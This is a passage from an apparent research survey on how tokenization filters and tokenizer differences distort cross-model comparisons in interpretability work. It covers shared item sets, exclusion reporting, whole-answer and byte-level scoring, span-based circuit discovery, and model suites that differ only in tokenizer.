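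One of their two main methods restricts which layers can read the name, and they applied it only to the one-token group. They report no comparison by token count for the other method, which cuts off selected tokens' attention to the name. The one-token names are also mostly surnames, such as Einstein and Picasso, while nearly all the two-token names are full names, such as Emily Dickinson, so a difference between the groups could come from the form of the name rather than the number of tokens.

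Busigin and Pinter's artificial splits would allow a much closer match. A researcher could run the indirect-object task with "Mary" as one token and again as two, keeping the name, its frequency and the sentence the same. If the circuit found on whole names also worked on split ones, apart from some added early components, the usual filter would matter less for that task. If the circuit found on each version failed on the other, even after repeated searches and edge-level evaluation, that would be strong evidence of a different mechanism.

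Artificial splits are unusual input, so the experiment would also need names that the tokenizer normally splits. These are hard to match for frequency within one model, because frequency largely determines which names get split. Comparing model families could help, because some names that one family's tokenizer splits stay whole in another's. Gemma's 106 extra items in the knowledge-conflict study are an example, since both answers are whole in Gemma but at least one is split in Llama and Qwen.

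## Shared item sets and the reporting of exclusions

When tokenizers differ, the most common remedy is to test every model on the shared item set, which contains only the items that pass the tokenization filter for all of them. Petroni and colleagues did this with LAMA's common vocabulary, and later studies of the indirect-object task did it with names. This removes the composition error, but it excludes more items when the tokenizers are less similar.

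### How quickly a shared set shrinks

Vera Zúñiga measured this loss in *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026). Zúñiga gave each model the same token twice and recorded which token it ranked highest next. The top-ranked token is sometimes a third copy and sometimes a different token, and the pattern over thousands of tokens helps identify a model's family.

The candidates were the 2,000 most frequent words in 2,000 documents from the Pile, a text collection on which Pythia and several other models were trained. Vera Zúñiga took each word with and without a leading space, added single printable characters and some whitespace, and fixed the resulting list of 4,090 strings before loading any model. A string counted as shared only if it was exactly one token for every model.

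| Models compared | Shared strings | Share of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models trained on the Pile | 3,471 | 85% |
| Nineteen models in seven tokenizer groups | 3,355 | 82% |
| The twelve, plus one with a 30,000-entry non-Latin vocabulary | 152 | 4% |

Widening the comparison from twelve models to nineteen removed 116 strings from the shared set, while adding the single non-Latin model to the twelve removed 3,319. The number of models matters much less than how different their tokenizers are. If twelve tokenizers each independently kept a random 80% of the strings, only 7% would remain in the shared set. The actual figure is 85%, partly because eleven of the twelve models use the vocabulary of GPT-2 or GPT-NeoX, and partly because the candidate strings are so common that most large English vocabularies contain them.

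The 152 remaining strings may include very few words. Up to about 190 of the candidates were single characters, with or without a space, and a tokenizer built for another script usually still includes Latin letters, digits and punctuation.

A large vocabulary excludes far fewer items. Among the ten tokenizers that Churchill and Skiena compared, one with 200,000 entries largely contains the vocabularies of most of the others, so adding its model would probably exclude few items. A model's family name is a poor guide to how much its vocabulary overlaps with another model's. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), 24,184 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens are also in Mistral's vocabulary, but only 9,651 are in Llama 3's.

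Vocabulary overlap still only roughly predicts how many test items will remain after filtering. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025), for example, removed the markers for leading spaces before comparing vocabularies, so "house" and " house" counted as the same entry. A word could then count as shared even if one tokenizer had only the first form and another only the second. Researchers therefore need to run every tokenizer on the answers as they appear in the prompt.

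### What the comparison loses

The least compatible tokenizer determines the size of a shared set, because any item it excludes is dropped for every model. Gemma, for instance, would lose its 106 extra knowledge-conflict items. The shared set is also skewed even further towards common strings than each model's own surviving set.

Results for two models can also change when a third joins the comparison, even if neither of the first two has changed. Vera Zúñiga warns that when figures come from different sets of strings, "a number from one may not be set beside a number from another". The paper follows this rule by using the same 3,355 strings to compare two changes to a Pythia model. The model's responses agreed with the original's 90% of the time after its weights were rounded to 8 bits, but only 64% of the time after duplicates were removed from the training text.

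Using the same items does not guarantee a sound comparison. Vera Zúñiga recorded whether each model repeated each string and counted the strings on which two models differed. This count mostly reflected how many strings each model repeated, with a correlation of 0.91, and matched only seven of twelve models to another member of their own family. Comparing the models' different next tokens, string by string, reduced the correlation to −0.09 and matched ten of the twelve.

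### Pairwise sets and byte-level anchors

Vera Zúñiga names two ways to avoid the drop to 152 strings but uses neither. One is to give each pair of models its own shared set. The non-Latin model would then reduce the number of strings only in comparisons that include it, and comparisons between the other models would keep their thousands of strings.

The drawback is that the pairs are no longer comparable. If A and B agree on 70% of 3,400 strings, and A and C agree on 50% of 152, the difference could come from the models or from the strings. Vera Zúñiga therefore combines pairwise sets with "per-pair normalisation", which could mean comparing each pair's agreement with the level expected by chance on its strings. This would correct for strings on which any two models tend to agree, but it would not make 152 short strings informative about words. Agreement also does not carry over from pair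 to pair. A mechanism might replicate between A and B on one set and between B and C on another, without any evidence that A and C share it.

The other suggestion is to use byte-level anchors, which define positions by bytes instead of tokens. A text in UTF-8 has the same bytes whichever tokenizer processes it, so the end of "Thimphu" is at the same byte position whether the name is one token or three. Researchers could then locate every string in every model, although a name split into several tokens would still have no single logit.

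*TokSuite* (2025) uses bytes to match vocabulary entries across tokenizers. It combines the entries into one large vocabulary instead of keeping only the overlap, and gives each shared entry the same starting values in every model. According to *TokLens* (Chiu, 2026), the suite contains 14 models that differ only in their tokenizers. Interpretability researchers could use them to measure how much difference tokenization alone can make, on a shared item set or on separate ones.

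### Random word lists instead of a common one

In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) argues that a common list is unnecessary. The study measures how many instructions a model can follow at once. Each instruction is a replacement rule, such as "lake" to "stone", and the model has to apply all the rules to a meaningless stream of nouns. Kutomanov uses single-token words so that a model cannot replace half a word and the prompt's length does not depend on which words it contains.

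The list began with the 123,455 entries of a pronouncing dictionary, of which 115,533 contained only lowercase Latin letters. It ended with 2,220 words, but tokenization caused only a small part of this loss. Rules about length, syllables and grammar had already reduced the list to 3,581 singular nouns of one syllable. Requiring each word to be a single token in the tokenizers of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5 then removed 1,361 of them, or 38%. Readers can calculate how many words tokenization removed because Kutomanov gives the number left after each step.

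For a model with a different tokenizer, Kutomanov would build a new list by the same rules and check it only against that tokenizer. Averaging each measurement over many random draws of words is supposed to keep the models comparable, but the paper measures only GPT-4o mini, so it does not test this. The paper also describes a fixed list as a way to make data from different models comparable, which is closer to the usual remedy.

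Averaging over random draws removes the luck of any one draw, but not a difference between the lists. Suppose two lists share 2,000 words, and one has another 220 on which a model is 10 percentage points less accurate than on the shared words. The model's average on the longer list is lower by 220/2,220 × 10, or about one point, however many draws the researcher makes. That is negligible for most purposes, but it matters more for Kutomanov's main measure, the number of rules a model can handle while getting 95% of the replacements right, because one point is a fifth of the 5% error allowed.

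The argument therefore holds if the words are nearly interchangeable for the task, or if the lists differ so little that the extra words hardly affect the average. Kutomanov designed the task to make words interchangeable. To help check whether they are, anyone can regenerate the published tasks from their random seeds and compare the model's success rates on common and rare words. If the two rates are close, separate lists should do little harm. Copying a repeated sequence may be similar, although the Pythia experiments found that circuits can be less complete for rare words.

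Factual recall does not meet these conditions. No number of random draws from Llama's surviving knowledge-conflict items would ever include an author.

Separate lists can also be good enough when a difference between models is large and does not correspond to differences in their tokenizers. Busigin and Pinter built a separate pool of single-token words for each of their twelve models, with 8,933 words for Llama-2-7b. They found a divide between models with rotary position encoding and models with learned positions. The choice of tokenizer does not match this divide, so differences between the word pools are unlikely to explain it. A gap of a few percentage points between two models would need much more care.

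### What researchers already report

Whichever remedy researchers choose, readers need to know what the filter removed. The most useful practice so far is to count the surviving items by category and model, as Pandere and colleagues did for the knowledge-conflict data, because a total can hide the complete loss of a small group. In one of Vera Zúñiga's tests, rounding a Pythia model's weights to 4 bits changed whether it repeated a string in only 8 of 3,471 cases. But the original model had repeated only those eight strings, and the rounded model repeated none.

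A good format for reporting the reasons for exclusion comes from outside interpretability. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) started with 251 candidate studies from two sources and excluded 71. Its table has a row for each reason, such as missing or private data, and a column for each source, so readers can see that 16 of the 100 studies from one source were excluded and 55 of the 151 from the other. A table for a comparison of language models would have a column for each model.

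The order of the steps affects such a table. If Kutomanov had applied the single-token requirement first, it would have removed many long or unusual words that the table now attributes to other rules. Researchers should therefore report the order of the steps, and preferably the number of items that fail each requirement on its own.

Counts do not identify the items, so a record of the retained subset is useful. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models whether statements were true or false. They allowed five spellings of each answer, such as " true" and " TRUE", and dropped those that a model's tokenizer splits. They recorded the remaining spellings in each run's metadata and averaged the logits over them, so that a model with more spellings would not get a larger score. This filter removes spellings rather than test items, but the same kind of record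 would work for items.

Averaging over spellings can still bias the result when the two answers keep different spellings. If a tokenizer keeps " TRUE" whole but splits " FALSE", only the average for "true" includes a spelling in capitals. The model probably gives that spelling a low score, which would pull the result towards "false". Dropping spellings in matching pairs, so that " TRUE" is excluded whenever " FALSE" is, would prevent this.

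Ahmad and colleagues also applied a correct-answer filter and listed their sample sizes in one table. From 1,208 usable facts, their main experiments used 532 pairs of statements for Llama, 583 for Gemma, 478 for Qwen and 598 for Mistral. Readers cannot tell from these counts how many pairs the models have in common. All 478 of Qwen's pairs could be in each of the other three sets, or no pair could be in all four. A published list of item identifiers for each model would show the overlap. They do report the size of the shared set for their comparison of Llama's base and instruction-tuned versions, which both answer the same 240 pairs correctly.

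In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 300 prompts to 18 models and used another model to discard responses that were irrelevant, unfinished or cluttered with stray text. They list the percentage discarded for each model, which was mostly below 4% but reached 24% for a base version of OLMo 3 in a separate comparison. They then analysed only the prompts for which every model in a comparison had at least 30 valid responses. They report that this left 279 prompts for the 18 models and 263 for the comparison with base models. Because each comparison had its own shared set, including the base models did not shrink the main one.

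Their filter was based on response quality, so a model that gave some bad responses to a prompt could still have 30 good ones. A tokenizer splits a given item the same way every time, so shared sets are likely to shrink faster under a tokenization filter.

Grouping models by tokenizer instead of by name also helps. Shani and colleagues did this for more than 40 models and found that Phi-4 belonged with the Qwen models, not with the earlier Phi models. They also report the average number of tokens per test item, which ranges from 1.65 for BERT and Gemma to 2.35 for Mistral. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries and Gemma's has 256,000, so vocabulary size alone would not have predicted their equal averages. The average does not show how many items are single tokens. An average of two, for example, could mean that every item has two tokens or that half have one and half have three.

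Chiu's TokLens software calculates a more direct figure, the single-token retention rate, which is the fraction of words that a tokenizer keeps whole. On English Wikipedia text, the rate ranges from 0.61 for GPT-2 to 0.73 for Gemma-2. For Arabic, it is below 0.01 for most of the 24 tokenizers Chiu tested, and for Vietnamese it is between 0.07 and 0.20. Before writing any items, researchers could use the rate to estimate what fraction they would lose. If an item needs two single-token answers and each passes independently, 37% of items would remain for GPT-2 and 53% for Gemma-2.

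These estimates are probably too high for a list of facts or names, because running text repeats its most common words, while a test set may use each name only once. Newman and colleagues kept only 36% of their list of verbs for GPT-2, although they required two forms of each verb to be single tokens.

In a multilingual comparison, tokenization and correct-answer filters are likely to remove items from the same languages. Chiu found that models did better on a multilingual benchmark in languages with higher retention rates. The amount of training text in each language may explain much of this correlation. Whatever the cause, a language that loses most of its items to the tokenization filter may lose many of the rest because the model answers them wrongly. Separate counts for the two filters would show how many items each one removed.

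### Checklists

Three recent checklists for research of this kind cover exclusions only indirectly. In the NeurIPS checklist, which Trott includes with the paper on generalizability, researchers state whether their paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results. They can truthfully answer yes if they release code containing the tokenization filter, even if they never report how many items it removed.

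*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes a standard for reporting interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form that lets an auditor recompute the statistics. The standard does not name exclusion counts, though they would fit easily into such a form. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an automated evaluator whose checklist includes whether the stated experiments match the code. That check could catch a filter that is in the code but not in the paper, but it would not catch missing exclusion counts if the paper mentions the filter.

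To fill the gap, one could also ask how many items tokenization removed for each model and category, and how many the models still share.

### A worked report

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an attention head in model A has a counterpart in model B, from another family. The pool has 1,000 facts about languages, currencies, capitals and painters, each with a counterfactual prompt. The researcher patches the head's output from the counterfactual prompt into the model's run on the original prompt, and counts an item as changed if the model switches to the counterfactual answer. The numbers in this example are invented.

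The report first gives the losses by reason, in the order in which the researcher applied the requirements.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the pool | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answer is more than one token | −430 | −300 |
| Counterfactual answer is more than one token | −120 | −90 |
| Paired prompts differ in length | −70 | −60 |
| Surviving set | 380 | 550 |

The researcher tokenized every answer with its leading space and did not filter for correct answers. If a model already preferred the counterfactual answer before patching, the item stayed in the set and counted as unchanged.

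The second table gives the survivors by category, with the results on the shared items.

| Category | Pool | Kept for A | Kept for B | Shared | Changed in A (shared) | Changed in B (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 300 | 240 | 270 | 230 | 184 | 184 |
| Currencies | 200 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 19 |
| Capitals | 400 | 80 | 160 | 70 | 21 | 21 |
| Painters | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | – | – |
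| Total | 1,000 | 380 | 550 | 350 | 225 | 224 |

The third table compares the possible summaries. Its last row gives the worst-case bounds for the whole pool, which assume that patching would change either none or all of the missing items.

| Items changed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared set (350 items) | 64% | 64% |
| Own surviving set (380 and 550 items) | 63% | 53% |
| Possible range for the full pool | 24–86% | 29–74% |

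The gap of 10 percentage points between the models' results on their own sets disappears on the shared items. It comes almost entirely from B's 200 extra items, of which patching changed only 69 (35%). With only the results on each model's own set, the researcher would probably have reported that the head matters more in A. The gap is about three times its standard error, so it would pass an ordinary significance test.

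Reporting only the shared set would also have hidden that the head does less in B on those extra items, most of which are about capitals and currencies. The researcher cannot tell whether the same is true in A.

The main claim should therefore be only that patching the head changes about 64% of the shared items in each model, and that two-thirds of those items are about languages. There is no evidence about painters in A, and evidence from only 20 items in B. The researcher also reports that 205 shared items changed in both models, 20 only in A and 19 only in B, to show how precise the agreement is. These counts give a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +4 percentage points for the difference between the models on items of this kind.

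Finally, the researcher publishes a file with one row per item in the original pool, including the excluded items. Each row lists the category and, for each model, the token counts of both answers and both prompts, the reason for any exclusion, and the result. Anyone who adds a third model can work out the new shared set and recalculate the results for A and B on it without running either model again.

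## Methods that keep multi-token and unequal-length items

Even a careful count of exclusions cannot show how a model handles the painters' names that its tokenizer splits. To include those items, researchers have to change how they score answers, align prompts or ask the question. Each change lets in more items but also alters what the experiment measures.

### Scoring a whole answer

A three-token name has no logit of its own, but the model still assigns it a probability. This is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. The name's log-probability is the sum of the logarithms of these three probabilities.

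BEAR, the test of factual knowledge by Wiland and colleagues, ranks answers by this sum. For the capital of Uganda, it puts each candidate into the sentence "The capital of Uganda is ___." and adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence. In their illustration, the sentence scores −6.2 with Kampala, −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires, so the model gets the fact right. The words before the answer add the same amount to every score, so they don't affect the ranking.

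Models like BERT do not process text from left to right, so Wiland and colleagues hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens. If they hid only the "To" of "Togo", the model could easily predict it from the visible "go", so they hide the rest of the word as well.

This method keeps every item for every model, and Wiland and colleagues used it to compare 22 models of both types. It needs a fixed list of candidate answers and one run for each candidate, or more for models like BERT. Because the candidates are given, it tests whether a model can pick out the right answer, which is easier than producing it. A common name may score well after any country, but each answer in BEAR is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always preferring the same name.

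Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, averaged the log-probabilities instead of adding them. They translated LAMA into 53 languages for multilingual BERT, which has "Hamburg" as one token but splits the French "Hambourg" into "Ham" and "bourg". For an answer e with l tokens, they put l masks in the sentence and calculated

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log P(m_i = e_i \mid t_l)$$

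where t_l is the sentence with l masks, m_i is the i-th mask and e_i is the i-th token of the answer. The model fills all the masks at once, so it has to guess "bourg" without seeing "Ham".

When multilingual BERT chose among the known answers for a relation, it ranked the correct multi-token answer first 17% of the time, compared with 3% when it could choose any tokens. Part of this gain comes from having fewer wrong answers to choose from. The translations did not cover every fact in every language, so Kassner and colleagues divided the model's score in each language by its English score on the same facts.

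The scoring rule can decide which answer wins. Suppose a model gives answer A, a single token, a log-probability of −2.0. Answer B has three tokens, with log-probabilities of −1.5, −0.3 and −0.3. For the last row of the table, suppose A is 4 bytes long and B is 10.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | −2.0 | −2.1 | A |
| Average per token | −2.0 | −0.7 | B |
| First token only | −2.0 | −1.5 | B |
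| Sum divided by bytes | −0.50 | −0.21 | B |

The model gives A a slightly higher probability than B, 13.5% against 12.2%. But B has the higher average because its last two tokens are easy to predict after the first, as the later pieces of a split name often are.

Now suppose a second model gives A and B the same probabilities, but its tokenizer keeps B as one token. B's average is then −2.1, so A ranks higher. A researcher using the average would conclude that the models disagree about the fact, when only their tokenizers differ. The sum gives the same ranking for both models. Every extra word lowers the sum, which puts "Vincent van Gogh" at a disadvantage to "Rembrandt", but this happens with any tokenizer.

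Scoring only the first token, as Li and colleagues did for capitals and Zhang and colleagues did for countries, takes the least compute. It needs no extra runs and keeps the ordinary logit difference. It fails completely when two answers start with the same token, as 38 and 35 do under a digit-by-digit tokenizer, or "South Korea" and "South Africa" do under a tokenizer that splits them at the space.

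Partial overlaps are harder to notice. If a tokenizer keeps " Niger" whole but splits " Nigeria" into " Niger" and "ia", the score for Niger includes the probability of Nigeria. A tokenizer that keeps both names whole avoids this, so the same item can be sound for one model and misleading for another. Researchers can require the two names to start with different tokens. This removes fewer items than requiring single-token names, but which items it removes still depends on the tokenizer.

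### Scoring by bytes

Dividing the sum by the number of bytes, as in the last row of the table, adjusts for length without depending on how the tokenizer splits the answer. The benchmark released with *TokSuite*, the set of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, uses this rule. The rule still favours long answers whose endings are easy to guess, but it does so equally for every model. Comparisons between scripts remain difficult because in UTF-8 a basic Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and most Chinese characters three.

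Researchers can also calculate a probability for each byte. The probability that the next byte is "3" is the sum of the probabilities of all tokens that begin with "3". For Llama, these include the tokens for 3, 35, 38 and 312, and their sum can be compared with the probability that Gemma assigns to its single token "3". Probabilities for later bytes are harder to calculate because several token sequences can produce the same text.

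This makes the models' behaviour comparable, but they can still compute the answer at different token positions. The "8" of 38 would still depend mostly on the last prompt token in Llama and on the token after it in Gemma, so patching the last prompt token would interrupt the two models at different stages.

*TokSuite* reports that an existing method for computing byte-level probabilities gave only limited improvement on its benchmark. The benchmark measures how well models handle misspelled or oddly formatted text, so this result is weak evidence about how useful the method is for comparing circuits.

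### Circuits for answers of several tokens

For activation patching, the obvious replacement for the logit difference is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, each summed over its tokens. The two measures are identical for single-token answers, because log-probabilities are logits minus a constant that is the same for every candidate token.

With longer answers, the constant cancels only through the first token that differs. After that, the model's input differs between the two answers, so the constants differ too. Researchers can no longer divide the measure as neatly among the model's components. They also need two runs per item, one with each answer added to the prompt.

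Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids comparing two answers. Sun's "next-token patching" measures how much a patch changes the model's predictions at each token of the correct answer:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{KL}\left(P(t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i}) \,\|\, P^{\text{do}}(t_i \mid p, t^*_{<i})\right)$$

Here p is the prompt, t*_{<i} is the correct answer before token i, P is the original model and P^do is the patched one. KL divergence is zero if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. An alternative, "joint-token patching", compares the distributions over whole answers, including those that begin with a wrong token. It captures how the tokens depend on one another, but it has to average over the model's possible continuations, which takes a lot of compute for long answers.

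Sun applied next-token patching to addition in Gemma-2-2b, which Mueller and colleagues left out of their arithmetic circuits because its tokenizer splits numbers. Sun ran a separate search for each combination of number lengths, from one to eight digits, which gave 64 sets of edge scores. These fell into about five groups, including one for problems with a longer first number and another for problems with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths sometimes changed Gemma's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

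A digit-by-digit tokenizer therefore doesn't have to exclude a model from circuit research, but it makes the model's results harder to compare with Llama's. For 27 + 64, Llama's score would have one term, for 91, while Gemma's has two, and the second is calculated as if the model had already written the 9. KL divergence also counts every change in the predictions, including a shift from one wrong answer to another, so a component could score highly without helping the model choose the right answer over a wrong one.

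### Spans instead of token positions

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) handles prompts of different lengths by replacing token positions with spans, which are groups of neighbouring tokens that play the same role.

Automatic circuit searches usually avoid the problem of position by summing each edge's scores over the whole prompt. Haklay and colleagues found that this distorts the ranking of edges, because a positive score at one position can cancel a negative one at another, and a weak effect at many positions can outrank a strong effect at one. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, cancellation changed 17% of the edges in the top 1%, while using a different sample of sentences changed about 4%.

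Keeping positions separate avoids these errors, but then each position has to mean the same thing in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues ensure this with a schema, a list of spans that applies to the whole dataset. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", for example, the span "subject" contains "war". In another prompt, it might contain "Black Plague", however many tokens that takes. The method has five steps:

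1. Divide every prompt into the same spans in the same order, with each token in exactly one span.
2. Estimate the effect of each edge between tokens. The estimate multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient, which is how fast the measured output changes with that activation.
3. Add up the scores of all the token-level edges that correspond to the same edge between spans, and average the totals over the prompts.
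4. Build a circuit by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that connects to it.
5. To test the circuit on a prompt, convert it back into token-level edges and ablate all the others.

The third step gives an edge e between spans the score

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where D is the set of prompts, f_x(e) is the set of token-level edges that e stands for in prompt x, and g_x is the estimate from the second step.

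In GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, the resulting circuits matched the full model's top prediction as often as ordinary circuits several times their size, and on the greater-than task they needed orders of magnitude fewer edges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write the schemas and label the prompts. When it also received a record of which tokens mattered most to the model under study, its schemas worked about as well as those written by people.

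The choice of spans matters. Without that record, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, but with it, Claude separated the first two digits from the last two, as human researchers had, and the small circuits became more faithful. There is no agreed way to choose a schema, and Haklay and colleagues recommend fitting it to each model and task. A comparison between models would instead need a single schema for all of them, so that "the first number" could be a common position for Llama and Gemma even though it is one token in Llama and two in Gemma.

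Even then, the scores would depend on the tokenizer. An attention edge from a three-token span to a two-token span combines six token-level edges, so splitting a name into more tokens adds more terms to the sum. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel within a span. Researchers could check for both problems by comparing the scores of names with different token counts.

Schemas also reintroduce some exclusions. The spans must come in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat sentences that begin "When Mary and John" separately from those that begin "When John and Mary" if John is the giver in both. They also dropped prompts that Claude labelled invalidly, up to 10% in each run, and tested all the circuits on the prompts that remained in every run.

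The method does little to relax the two tokenization requirements. Schemas allow items to differ in length, but the second step subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, so the two prompts in a pair must still align. For a test of gender bias, Haklay and colleagues replaced the counterfactual prompts with averages over 16 examples. The answers in that test came from 32 single-token professions.

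They also left Llama-3-8B out of the greater-than task because its tokenizer does not split years into pairs of digits. The model produced blank space instead of the end of a year and got 0% of the items right, compared with 100% for GPT-2 small.

### Padding

Padding is simpler than writing a schema because it only adds filler tokens to the shorter text. Sun used it to study responses in which a model explains its reasoning before answering. The model runs on the prompt plus enough filler to match the length of its response. Activations from this run then replace those from a run on the response. This shows which components the model needs to write the response rather than nothing.

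Sun applied this method to Llama-3.1-8b and Gemma-2-9b on a task of judging whether statements about sport were plausible. Sun found that edge scores were more consistent across random parts of the dataset when the models reasoned step by step.

Researchers could adapt Sun's padding to align two counterfactual prompts, which it does not currently do. If a tokenizer splits "13" into two tokens but keeps "3" as one, they could put a filler token before the "3" so that everything after the filler lines up. The model would then process a token that rarely, if ever, appeared mid-sentence in its training data, and patching at that position would replace a digit with filler. Masking the filler from attention might help, but it could leave a gap in the position numbering.

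For this pair, the prompts for Gemma would need filler and those for Llama would not, so the bias would differ between models. Adding filler to prompts that already line up would show how much the filler affects the results.

### Letters as answers

Researchers can offer several answers and ask the model for a letter instead of scoring a long answer. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes such multiple-choice questions. Results on them were nearly equal for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, but differed between the two models in the search for an arithmetic carry.

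Even a single letter can have different tokens, depending on whether a space comes before it. In Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested whether it matters which one researchers score, by putting the space either at the end of the prompt or in the answer. Fifteen models did better on a large set of exam questions when the space was part of the answer, though the gain was not statistically significant for two of them.

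On one of the other datasets, the gain for Qwen 2.5 72B exceeded 11 percentage points. The choice also changed which model came first on the exam questions:

| Model | "D" | " D" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

A correct-answer filter would therefore keep different items depending on where this space goes. The space also matters in circuit studies because it changes the last token of the prompt, where researchers often patch. *Mind the Gap* recommends making the space part of the answer.

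Tokenizers can also merge an option's label with the punctuation around it. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions about images, using 48 formats. In some formats, such as "(A)", most of the tokenizers merged the bracket and the letter into one token, "(A", so the token "A" never appeared. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate. When the bracket and letter were merged, accuracy was on average 43 percentage points lower for LLaVA-1.5 and 18 points lower for Qwen2-VL, but it hardly changed for Qwen2.5-VL.

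Merging is probably only part of the explanation, since the formats also differ in other ways. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that a model does badly when the merged token's input vector is very different from the plain letter's. But the two vectors were about equally dissimilar in Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, and only Qwen2-VL did badly. For circuit research, the simplest precaution is to choose a format that keeps the letter separate in every tokenizer. If the letter is separate in one model and merged with a bracket in another, patching its token also replaces the bracket in the second model.

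A larger problem is that choosing a letter is a different task from producing an answer. A model that cannot name a painter might still recognize the name in a list or rule out the other options. When Rosenthal and colleagues removed the options and asked for free answers, the ranking of the models changed. On three datasets, the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.09 and 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order.

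They also found attention heads that seem to copy the chosen label. Accuracy was higher for label types where these heads more clearly favoured one option, with a correlation of 0.93 on both datasets they checked. The correlation is suggestive, but they compared only four label types on one dataset and five on the other. If such heads dominate a circuit, finding it in two models would be much stronger evidence about how the models select from a list than about how they recall the fact.

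### Separating input tokens from output tokens

Better scoring and alignment cannot show whether two models have different mechanisms because of their tokenizers or for some other reason. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested this directly in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* by training small transformers to add three-digit numbers. The models read each number either as one token or digit by digit and, independently of that, wrote the result either as one token or digit by digit.

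All numbers were written with the units digit first, so each digit of the result depended only on digits the model had already reached. Linear probes were trained to predict the result from the activations at the equals sign. In models that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could predict only the first digit the model was about to write, and did little better than chance on the others. In models that wrote the whole number at once, the probes could predict all three digits by the last layer. How a model read its input made little difference to this pattern.

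Output tokens can therefore change what a model computes at the very position where circuit studies usually measure it.

Input tokens mattered more when the numbers were in their normal order, where a carry can affect the first digit. Among models that wrote one digit at a time, a probe correctly identified the second digit 29% of the time if the model also read digits separately, and 69% of the time if it read each number whole. The finding that output tokenization matters most may not fully apply to real models, because they use this normal order and because the models tested had only four layers and were trained only on addition.

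Baeumel and colleagues also surveyed 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning. Only 11 mentioned how the models tokenize numbers, while 83 compared models that tokenize numbers in different ways without mentioning it.

### Larger models that differ only in the tokenizer

*TokSuite* makes a similar experiment possible with ordinary text. Its fourteen models have about a billion parameters each, not counting their vocabularies, and use existing tokenizers, including those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. Researchers could run the indirect-object task on the four models with these tokenizers to see whether the circuits differ when the architecture and training data are the same.

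Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text this represented depended on the tokenizer. It was 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer and about 100 with one that uses single bytes. The developers considered this fairer than giving some models more training steps than others. They also trained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain how well the models handled altered ones.

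Average accuracy on those altered questions was 17% to 27% lower than on the original questions, depending on the tokenizer. Model size made less difference. Accuracy fell by 26%, 26% and 22% respectively for three models with the same tokenizer and 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters. The developers had chosen original questions that most of the models would get right, which applied a correct-answer filter to the whole group.

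For circuit research, the main weakness is that the main set has only one model per tokenizer. Training the same model again can produce different attention heads, so a difference between two of these models might not come from the tokenizer. The models may also be too weak for arithmetic. The benchmark includes a few elementary sums but omits harder mathematics because results were inconsistent at this model size.

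Existing tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, such as vocabulary size and how they treat numbers. A larger collection makes it easier to separate the effects of these differences. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models while varying only how the tokenizer was built. The accompanying release, *Tokenizer ablations*, contains 220 models with 94 tokenizers. Models in the same group received the same documents in the same order. Five of the tokenizers use the same method and training text but have vocabularies of about 64,000 to 200,000 entries, so researchers could use their models to see whether a circuit changes as more names become single tokens. The collection has models of four sizes, from 0.22 to 1.27 billion parameters.

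According to the documentation, some tokenizers deleted line breaks and others broke up characters in scripts such as Bengali and Thai, so Meister withheld the affected models or replaced them with retrained ones.

These models would need some care in circuit research. They have a component that mixes each token with the one before it, which could do part of what previous-token heads do in other models. Users also have to add a start-of-text token themselves, or the models receive input unlike anything in their training.

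The developers of both collections measured behaviour and did not look for circuits. Probably no one has yet made the comparison that would show how much tokenization alone changes a circuit.

Researchers probably can't correct statistically for the effect of tokenization on a circuit in existing models by using a single measure, such as the share of words that a tokenizer keeps whole, because no such measure reliably predicts even a model's performance. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*, examined 159 models in nine languages and found no measure that worked consistently across model families, tasks and languages. Meister found that some measures of a tokenizer do predict how well its model handles language, with correlations of up to 0.80. The relationship may have been clearer there because Meister's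 models differed only in their tokenizers.
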